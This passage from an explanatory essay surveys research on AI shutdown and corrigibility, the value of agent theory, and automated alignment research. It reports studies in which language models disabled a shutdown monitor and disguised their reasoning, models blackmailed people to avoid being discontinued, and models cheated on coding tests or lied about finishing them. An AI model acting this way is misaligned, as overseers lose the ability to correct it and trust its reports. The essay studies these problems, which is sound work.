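Designers could instead build in a bonus for obeying, but a finite bonus works only if it exceeds what the agent would gain by disobeying. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, an agent with 3 tasks left will obey, but one with 11 left will not. If the bonus were infinite, every obedient option would be worth infinity, so the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

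The solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, because no improvement on the task, however likely, makes up for any chance of disobedience.

Absolute priorities work badly under uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon think shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. However, their model assumes the agent knows for certain whether an option obeys the instruction. A real agent may be unsure, and might spend all its resources on making a successful shutdown very slightly more likely. The model also fixes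 the instruction before the agent chooses, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades people not to give the instruction. They leave open how to build a utility with such priorities into a working system.

### Making a goal accept updates

Hudson keeps the agent's original goal and changes how the agent earns reward for pursuing it. The designers first let the agent refuse, at no cost, any update that arrives through an approved channel. Shutdown counts as an update. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to pay for another way to avoid updates, such as disabling the channel. The designers then remove the reason to refuse. They reward each action as if the agent were going to refuse updates, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts them:

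R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

Q is the total reward the agent could expect under the original goal after taking action a in state s. The agent receives R as soon as it chooses an action, and it ignores later rewards.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first detour to press a button that disables the tile. The values below are invented, with δ = 0.1.

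| Choice | Value by the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight there, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the change. No other corrigible goal can do better. The agent also gains nothing by tampering with its reward, because it has already received the reward by the time its action takes effect.

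The theorem assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent holds. Preventing updates must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Because the agent plans as if it would refuse every update, it has no reason to keep the update channel working, and would dismantle it if that helped its goal. Agents built by utility indifference have the same fault. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might block updates as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone requests one. An extended version penalises the agent for creating non-corrigible agents, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

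In a grid experiment based on the robot example, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second experiment, which tested whether agents would accept a change of goal, a large reward for being updated worked about as well as the transformed goal.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the instructions simply told the models to pass the tests, and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated 92% of the time. The theory predicts this pattern,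 since the transformation makes a bad goal correctable without improving it. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the result doesn't show whether training would instil the transformed goal reliably.

### Correctability as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that an agent should have no goal except corrigibility. The other designs combine a willingness to accept correction with a separate goal, and have to stop that goal from overriding the willingness. Harms's agent would have no separate goal to weigh against correction. It would make coffee on request only because responding to requests is part of being under someone's control. Harms also hopes that a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and repair its remaining faults, so training wouldn't have to succeed perfectly the first time.

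His formal version measures the power of the person the agent answers to, which is roughly how much better things go by that person's values when they act on those values than when they act on others. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent makes whatever they request, acting on their real preference is worth 1 and acting on a randomly chosen one is worth 0.5 on average, so their power is 0.5. If the agent always makes tea, both are worth 0.5 on average and their power is 0. The measure therefore rewards the agent for being responsive, even if the person would have liked tea anyway.

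Harms admits that this measure is inadequate and calls the result "faux" corrigibility. An agent that maximised someone's power might force wealth and influence on them when they only wanted a drink. Without a better definition, no theorem shows that an agent with this single goal would accept correction.

### How much performance do the guarantees cost?

The designs differ both in what they assume and in what they give up.

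| Design | What is proved | What it depends on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-length preferences | The agent never pays to change its chance of shutdown | Training that instils the preferences | It won't pay to stay on, even when that would help people |
| Five utilities | It waits for approval, tells the truth and limits its impact | Accurate measures of each, and almost no weight on the future | People must approve every action |
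| Lexical priority | It never blocks a requested shutdown | A clear instruction and certainty about how to obey it | Nothing in the model until someone asks for shutdown |
| Corrigibility transformation | It accepts updates | Accurate predictions, and some cost to blocking updates | Nothing until someone requests an update |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Nothing yet | A better definition | It relies on people for all its direction |

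Thorstad argues that work on the shutdown problem has led to designs with a high "safety tax", or loss of performance in exchange for safety. His example is the agent with same-length preferences. In one grid, a life lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. It can collect coins worth 1 in the short life and 99 in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 99, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50. The neutral agent would still press it only half the time if the long life were worth 999. Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness because Cullen and colleagues compare each life only with others of the same length.

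Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it has to do good.

The example overstates the loss in ordinary use, because the agent chooses at random only when it can fix its own lifespan. When every option leaves some chance of each lifespan, it chooses the option that works best across them, and Thornley argues that this is enough to make it useful. The better scores in unfamiliar grids don't resolve Thorstad's objection, because they use the measure he criticises. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, and plan to test how well neutral agents perform overall.

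Some loss will remain, because the agent is designed not to sacrifice anything for a longer life. In the speech example, the neutral agent gives up about 8% of its expected score. A neutral robot might let its battery run out if recharging meant interrupting its work. People could make these decisions for the agent, by recharging the robot or giving the speechwriter more time. That would be easy with an office assistant but not with a space probe that nobody can reach.

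Thorstad's criticism also applies less to designs that don't reduce the agent's usefulness until someone asks for a shutdown or an update. The problem with these designs is that they depend on assumptions, such as that predictions of what would happen if the agent refused are accurate, or that the agent is certain how to obey. A developer might reasonably prefer a known loss of usefulness to an assumption nobody can check. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown and how much harm it could then do. Thorstad thinks existing arguments give little support for believing that either is high, while Thornley wants a safeguard that would still work if attempts to align the agent had failed.

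## Do theorems about ideal agents apply to the AI systems being built?

A theorem that an agent will accept shutdown covers only agents that meet its conditions. The AI systems companies build are neural networks that learn from data, and nobody can yet inspect one and tell whether it meets such conditions. Some researchers still expect theorems about ideal agents to explain these systems or to show how to build safer ones, while others think the theorems describe agents that nobody is building.

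### Momentum or fitness?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo traced much of this disagreement to a mindset he called realism about rationality. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which has an exact theory that physicists can write down in equations and use to prove things. Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness, which matters just as much to biology but can't be captured in a simple equation because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings. He thought this partly because human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy.

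We predict one another fairly well by assuming that people have beliefs and goals. Ngo asked what happens when we extend that model to a much more intelligent agent. It might be like using Newton's physics in place of relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like a cave dweller reasoning about outer space from experience with rocks. He later narrowed the question to how much we can learn about the systems that worry us from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. Biologists don't need a notion of perfect fitness, which may not make sense, and perfect rationality could be the same sort of extrapolation.

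Abram Demski, who worked on these theories at MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that the case for the research hardly depended on the answer. Biologists study fitness even though they can't calculate it, and the theory of evolution explained puzzling similarities between animals. Demski also denied that MIRI was mainly studying perfect rationality. He said it had inherited that ideal from older decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical inductors, for example, can be unsure about mathematics, unlike a perfect reasoner, though they still need enormous computing power.

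One critic answered that exactness matters because engineers can build on an exact theory without worrying that small errors will add up, as they did with relativity in GPS. But someone who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by testing them on animals than by studying evolutionary fitness.

Demski's reply is a good defence of studying agency, but a weaker defence of trying to prove that a system is safe. A theory like the theory of fitness can supply useful concepts and rough predictions. But a guarantee that an agent will never resist shutdown requires every step of the proof to hold, so the answer to Ngo's question matters more to Kosoy's programme than to someone who only wants to understand agents better. Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticised.

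### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value-learning agent in 2011, later led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In 2017 he published his view of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. He agreed that AIXI and existing decision theories were unsatisfactory, and that some mistakes in an advanced system's design would be catastrophic. But he had found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He gave rough probabilities:

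| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI | 25% |
| A mature theory would help significantly, if researchers did little other alignment work | 20% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from people, is more promising | 75% |
| A mature theory would help significantly, allowing for that other research | 10% |

Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work, which Dewey also counted against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviewers mostly saw little potential to reduce risk. Dewey recognised that this evidence was imperfect. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, but few philosophers had taken it up either.

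He instead favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that this doesn't require perfect accuracy. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and a system that asks its users what to do can improve from there. If so, a roughly right system tends to become more accurate, and an exact theory adds little.

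Soares replied for MIRI that some small early choices are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security flaws. He didn't expect anyone to prove an AI system's code free of bugs. He thought a project with a serious design flaw would most likely either fail to work at all or produce an obviously misaligned system that nobody could fix in time. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents for useful theory.

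Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so by his own reasoning that figure should probably be lower now. His 75% is harder to judge. Developers did later train AI on human text and feedback, but researchers still disagree about whether this will be enough to align much stronger systems.

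### What experiments leave open

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asks why researchers shouldn't just collect data on existing systems, look for patterns and revise their theories when new data contradict them. Kosoy answers that a trend can break when a system enters a new regime or developers switch to a different algorithm, and that researchers may then revise their theories too late.

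The recommendation system with the incomplete proxy shows how this could happen. True utility rose before it fell, so someone who had measured only the rise would have recommended more optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to expect the fall even without data. To apply it to a real system, we would only have to check its assumptions, such as whether the attributes compete for the same resources.

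Geoffrey Irving, who helped found the alignment nonprofit Resolution in 2026, gave a real example to 80,000 Hours. In about 2022 his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed inoffensive, but it would readily write racist poems. Sparrow was weak by current standards. Irving accepts that stronger models may generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the general problem that a model can do well by the measure it was trained on and still act unsafely when its inputs change or an adversary picks the worst possible prompt.

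Another of Irving's examples combines theory and experiment. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges, in the hope that the honest side will usually win. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested this with human debaters arguing about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. This problem was first found by experiment, but it is easy to model mathematically, and Irving argues on theoretical grounds that it could affect any method in which a system helps people supervise systems more capable than they are.

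Kosoy accepts that research needs both theory and experiment, but thinks theory has fallen behind. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can learn a lot about them without any data. Even an informal grasp of a theory helps, just as knowing what heat and entropy are helps an engineer reason about engines without calculating anything.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds a more ambitious argument, which applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand. An AI system without that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI, while a system with it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and anything we haven't accounted for is likely to make us miss. The second half of this argument relies on an assumption that Christiano rejects. Kosoy thinks that strong optimisation tends to produce capable agents one way or another,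 but that nothing comparable pushes them towards human values. The case for a complete theory therefore depends heavily on whether a nearly aligned system would correct itself or become less aligned, and neither side has a theorem that settles this for trained networks.

### Where would a correct specification go?

Even if researchers found exactly the right utility function, a company training a neural network would have no obvious place to put it. Its engineers choose the network's structure, the training data and a way of scoring outputs, and then an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. None of those numbers is a utility function that someone could replace. Coherence arguments also don't show that training will produce an agent that has a utility function.

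The engineers could use the function to score outputs during training, but only if a computer can evaluate it, which rules out most proposals that define a goal by simulating people or universes. Training would also shape the network's behaviour only through the situations it included. The language models trained to be neutral about shutdown, for example, still gave something up to influence it in most of their answers on the main test. This result doesn't refute Thornley's theorem about neutral agents, because the models aren't the agents it describes.

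Companies mostly write their specifications in prose. According to Irving, Anthropic trains its models towards a character that it explains at length, with a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. A model can follow prose that no one could turn into a formula, but its behaviour then depends on how it interprets the words. Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in prose, but the proof is about agents that maximise that goal, so it doesn't establish how a model will respond to a description of it.

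A formal goal fits more easily into a system that has a separate part for planning. In the Minecraft assistant, designers can see where the goal enters the search, at least during training. But that goal was only a list of blocks, and a language model that plans as it produces text has no separate part for planning.

Some language models have interfered with shutdown requests in tests, but researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to keep running or merely following conflicting instructions.

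Kosoy agrees that deep learning lacks a mathematical theory, and points out that its success is odd. Theorems show that in some cases no efficient algorithm can learn to imitate even another neural network, yet networks learn text, images and sound well. Real data must therefore have some property that makes them learnable. Kosoy suspects this property is related to how the world is made of parts, but no one has described it exactly.

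Kosoy sees three ways agent theory could still apply to real systems. Researchers could develop a theory of deep learning and connect it to agent theory, design new algorithms that they understand from the start, or reason by analogy. Engineers used analogy with Q-learning, a method of estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. They based the deep-learning version on a simple version that has a mathematical theory, although the deep-learning version has no comparable theory. Analogy has the best record so far, but it provides ideas without guarantees. New algorithms could come with guarantees, but companies would have little reason to use them unless they performed about as well as neural networks.

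Some evidence suggests that the ideal theory captures something real. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. In 2025 Peter Bloem reported that a model predicts text better if it first trains on a task resembling AIXI's way of weighing programs. This supports AIXI as an account of prediction, but it isn't evidence about goals, which alignment theorems need to cover.

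### Where the programmes stand

MIRI no longer puts theory first. In January 2024 it announced that it had turned to policy and public communication the year before. It now argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, though it continues some technical research. Kosoy attributes the change to MIRI's belief that too little time was left to develop the theory. Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably several decades away, and that any delay won through policy would be useful only if researchers used it to build the theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within two or three years. If he is right, a programme that needs decades would finish too late.

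Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), whose other member is Alexander Appel. The group spent about $400,000 in one year, with money from sources including MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher on the website Manifund but raised nothing. The group's main subjects include how learning algorithms can take advantage of a world made of parts. This work might explain why deep learning generalises or lead to a rival method with guarantees. The group also studies agents that reason about their own thinking, which Kosoy hopes will help with irreversible mistakes. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the programme's bottleneck is the number of competent researchers, because it still has more problems ready for work than people to work on them.

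Resolution is far larger, with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, launched it in 2026 under the name Sequent. Agent theory is only one of its subjects, which also include learning theory and methods for supervising systems more capable than people.

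Resolution also promises less than a proof that a given AI system is safe. It wants asymptotic guarantees, meaning that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution says it will not try to prove them for neural networks. Instead, it plans to assume that training has certain properties, prove what follows, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

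This is a sensible response to the problem of where a specification would go, because the theorems would concern training itself, but they would still describe an ideal process. If a theorem assumed that training always finds the best strategy in a debate, for example, someone would have to show that real training comes close enough. Resolution acknowledges that all of its projects could fail, and says it would also publish evidence that alignment is harder than people hope.

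Irving says AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He thinks they may be right to trust experiments, but all their evidence comes from systems people can still supervise. Theory lets researchers model a more capable system before anyone builds one.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026. Resolution cites the refutation of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI has also begun to improve results in alignment theory. For example, GPT-6 Astra tightened Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

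Irving thinks this could speed up theory more than experiments. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train AI systems to produce correct ones without asking people to judge each attempt. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly expresses the most optimism about automating work that researchers can check with formal methods or experiments.

Checking a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. If we asked an AI system to solve the shutdown problem but forgot Thornley's requirement that the agent be competent, it could propose an agent that does nothing, with a valid proof that it meets the stated requirements. A person would have to notice the missing requirement. Thorstad doubts that an agent should never cause its own shutdown, and a proof can't settle that question either, because it depends on what people want from the agent.

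Many disputes in this field would be much the same even if proofs had always taken no effort. Thorstad accepted Thornley's proofs but questioned whether they supported claims about catastrophe. Neth objected to the conditions in a theorem about proxies, not to its derivation. Harms has no theorem because corrigibility still lacks a good definition.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help researchers choose definitions, since one way to test a definition is to prove what follows from it. Soares and colleagues used the coin toss example in this way to expose a fault in utility indifference. An AI system that quickly found such examples would save researchers from working for years with a bad definition. It could also work on the backlog of problems in Kosoy's programme.

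It also becomes dangerously easy to produce impressive theorems from convenient assumptions. An AI system rewarded for proving that designs are safe would be optimising a proxy, and the easiest way to succeed might be to assume away the environments in which a design is dangerous, since the proof would still pass every check. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. This matters in practice for alignment, because someone has to understand a theorem's assumptions well enough to judge whether a particular machine satisfies them.

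A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* calls alignment more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and thinks AI systems aren't yet as good at this kind of judgement as the best researchers. It hopes to train models on records of experts' research decisions, but the value of a definition can take years to become clear. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls an unpublished paper whose real innovation was the definitions that made its theorem possible, rather than the theorem itself. Other mathematicians later built on those definitions in a 700-page book.

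## Does alignment demand unusual rationality of the people working on it?

Choosing good definitions takes judgement, and some researchers argue that alignment demands better judgement than science usually does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once an AI system can overpower people, a serious failure of alignment may leave nobody able to try again.
2. Experiments on weaker systems give weak or misleading evidence about what will work on that one.
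3. Wrong solutions are common, and many of them look right.
4. Scientists usually weed out wrong solutions by trying them and failing.
5. Alignment researchers therefore have to spot wrong solutions by reasoning, more reliably than scientists normally do.

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which calls the decisive moment the "first critical try". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that listed the simple ideas that work. The difficulty is finding those ideas without learning from failures first, as people normally would.

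The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began as part of MIRI and runs workshops on reasoning, made a more modest claim in 2016. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* announced that AI safety was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorse it. Collective epistemology here means how well people find out the truth together. The claim concerns where extra effort would do the most good, so it could be true even if people had many attempts at alignment.

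### Is there only one attempt?

Nobody in this debate denies that weaker systems will fail first. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which distinguishes the period before AI could kill everyone from the period after. Developers have to align a system in the first period, and the alignment has to hold under the conditions of the second. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try and fail, which would warn people, but one with a 95% chance would still be in a situation that nobody had tested.

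Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, because new models are expensive and improve slowly during training, and progress has been smooth so far.

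Smooth progress makes each step smaller, so a method that worked on the last system is more likely to work on the next. But it doesn't guarantee that people could recover from a failure at every step, so it may replace one critical try with a series of them. If each of 30 successive systems had a 2% chance of failing beyond recovery, the chance that at least one did would be about 45%.

### What can people learn beforehand?

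Paul Christiano accepts that there may be only one critical try, but his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that people can learn about alignment before it. For example, they can study toy models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding a network's workings that they can't yet meet. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they become more capable, so alignment wouldn't have to survive one enormous jump in capability.

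Yudkowsky worries that the worst problems appear late. An AI can't deliberately deceive its programmers until it is fairly capable. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, half of the others will appear only after it. Christiano answers that researchers can create deception on purpose and study it. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of what the later problems are, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those.

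Even so, Christiano agrees with part of the conclusion. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it, and he expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that fairly simple changes to training had worked well. In tests, earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of this kind of misbehaviour was essentially zero. But Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers could still read and understand what the models did.

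Success on easy mode can't settle how far the lessons carry over, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

### Wrong answers that look right

For most of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. The belief ended only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses this case to show how unreliable expert judgement can be without a decisive test. An example from alignment is utility indifference, which looked like a solution to the shutdown problem until people found that it gave an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working.

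Yudkowsky thinks the remedy is what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) explains why security differs from ordinary programming. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs won't hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one quickly. A powerful optimiser is dangerous because it too searches for rare states.

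The dialogue divides the skill into two parts. One, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will steal the users' password file, so the programmer encrypts it and hides the key. The programmer could also encrypt the key and hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who can read one hidden file can probably read the others.

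The deeper skill is to look for assumptions the design could do without. As long as the computer can recover a password, an attacker might find a way to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The system no longer depends on keeping the password file secret, although a careful designer would still protect it.

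Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should make it stop and wait for someone to check it after a set amount of improvement, instead of guessing how fast it could improve. The design is then safe at any speed, provided the stopping mechanism works.

This is good engineering advice, but the analogy doesn't show that alignment needs it. Computer systems need such defences because attackers exist. Whether an AI would search for ways around its safeguards depends on separate arguments about its goals. It is also unclear whether the two skills differ in kind, and Yudkowsky admits the boundary between them may be fuzzy.

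If alignment does need this way of thinking, most engineers would struggle to supply it. Someone securing a simple website can look up the standard defences, but *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* points out that the builder of an entirely new kind of system has to invent them.

### Is individual rationality what is missing?

Suppose the first four premises are true. People then need a substitute for repeated failure, but better individual reasoning is only one candidate.

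Knowledge of the subject also matters. Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky has any special expertise in how research makes progress. He also thinks Yudkowsky knows little about the current state of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and is too pessimistic about it. Critics of CFAR made a similar point about training. If AI safety raises questions in ethics or the philosophy of mind, AI researchers could work with specialists in those subjects, much as doctors do in medical ethics.

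Nobody is an expert on systems far more capable than people, so expertise can't fully replace general reasoning here. *AGI Ruin* warns that brilliant people from fields with quick feedback on whether results are right may do less well without it. But the warning applies to anyone who works without such feedback, including people who have trained themselves to reason well.

Alignment efforts may also fail because people work together badly. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd imagines a good team that is confident it could build a safe aircraft on its first try while racing a rival. Its members quarrel, discover too late that their parts don't fit together, and cut corners. Herd thinks much of MIRI's pessimism comes from expecting this sort of failure, which could happen even if alignment were fairly easy. If so, more time and better organisation might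 help more than cleverer researchers.

### Can people learn to reason this way?

Schneier thinks it is far easier to teach someone cryptography than a security mindset. Exercises exist for the easier part of that mindset. One professor set a test that asked for the first 100 digits of π, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For the deeper part, Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests only writing down the facts on which a system's safety depends and then asking whether you believe them, with the caveat that this will probably fail. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he doesn't know how to train others to notice fatal problems unprompted.

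Controlled studies of narrower skills are more encouraging. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a training game or watched a video about particular biases, such as looking only for evidence that confirms a belief. The game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% after two months or more. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

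Forecasting has a stricter test because predictions can be checked against what happens. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 on four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events. The organisers chose some volunteers at random to receive less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters' scores.

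These gains are real, but they come from tasks with known answers. A forecaster learns within months whether an election went as predicted, while an alignment researcher may never learn whether a rejected idea would have worked. Neither study tested whether people could find a hidden assumption in a new design.

CFAR's evidence about its own workshops is weaker. It surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year later, and reported gains on several measures, including well-being. The results were self-reported and there was no control group, so something else might have caused the gains. One former participant, who had hoped to see rationalist tycoons and Olympians within five years, thought the training had mainly helped awkward young engineers find friends and become 10 to 20% more productive.

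CFAR's decision to focus on AI safety also led commenters on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* to worry that its training would become biased, with students feeling pressure to accept that AI safety mattered instead of thinking it through. The worry had some basis, since one of CFAR's leaders later wrote that concern about AI had influenced what it taught and whom it admitted, even when its main workshops left the subject out. Supporters replied that a shared purpose helps people coordinate and that a hard, specific problem is a useful test of reasoning methods.

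But AI safety is a poor test in one respect. If feedback is as weak as the argument assumes, it is hard to tell whether a course has made anyone better at alignment research, and an organisation could easily mistake agreement with its views for good reasoning.

### When AI systems do the research

Developers hope to give much of alignment work to AI. Each generation of systems would help align the next and estimate the probability that the new one is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no system sabotages the work, because some of the tasks have no clear test of success and people make systematic errors in judging them. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a powerful one.

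Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but AI mistakes will probably be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Some errors will be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will also have far more work to check, and may eventually meet arguments they can't follow.

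Correct results can also mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each report that it passed a safety test. A safe system always passes such a test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case any system would pass them all. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 9%.

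Leike is more hopeful, arguing that developers only have to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust more than themselves, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could still read the system's work and have it replicate its most interesting findings many times. A commenter replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may make the same mistake every time, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

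AI models show signs of trouble even on tasks that are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task 29% of the time. They suggest testing automated research on problems that people solved too recently for the AI to have learned the solutions. *Can we safely automate alignment research* acknowledges many ways automation could fail but still favours trying very hard, because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up once AI accelerates the development of more capable systems.

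### What a proof can take over

Formal work reduces how much judgement people need. Once a computer has checked a proof, it doesn't matter whether the author was careless, biased or an AI trained to win approval. Bowkis and colleagues accordingly count proving a theorem among tasks with a clear test of success.

In the password example, a person still has to decide what the attacker can see, even with a proof of security. Someone might prove, given a standard assumption, that an attacker who reads the stored hashes can't feasibly recover a randomly chosen password. The proof wouldn't cover an attacker who reads the password from the computer's memory as the user types it.

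But a theorem does make that decision visible to other people. In Yudkowsky's exercise, designers list the facts on which safety depends, and a formal proof requires them to list at least the ones it uses. A specialist in memory attacks could then notice the gap even if they couldn't invent the design or follow the proof. This is a good reason to doubt that every important judgement has to come from a few exceptional reasoners.

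### Three claims about rationality

A commenter on Herd's essay traces MIRI's near-certainty of disaster partly to its confidence in specific claims about how advanced AI must think. The argument that alignment demands unusual rationality because there is only one attempt doesn't depend on those claims. The first dangerous system could be a neural network with inconsistent preferences that no neat theory describes. Its designers would still need exceptionally good judgement if no test would reveal the danger beforehand and people couldn't recover from its failure.

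The claim that capable agents must be rational could also be true even if the other two claims are false. Every capable system might come to choose well by its own standards, while good choices differed so much between tasks that no short theory covered them. If such systems improved slowly and failed in ways that people survived, ordinary engineering might be enough to align them.

A simple theory of rational choice could be correct even if no trained system followed it, just as the rules of arithmetic hold for people who add badly. Such a theory might make alignment less demanding, because people of ordinary ability can often use a method they could not have invented.
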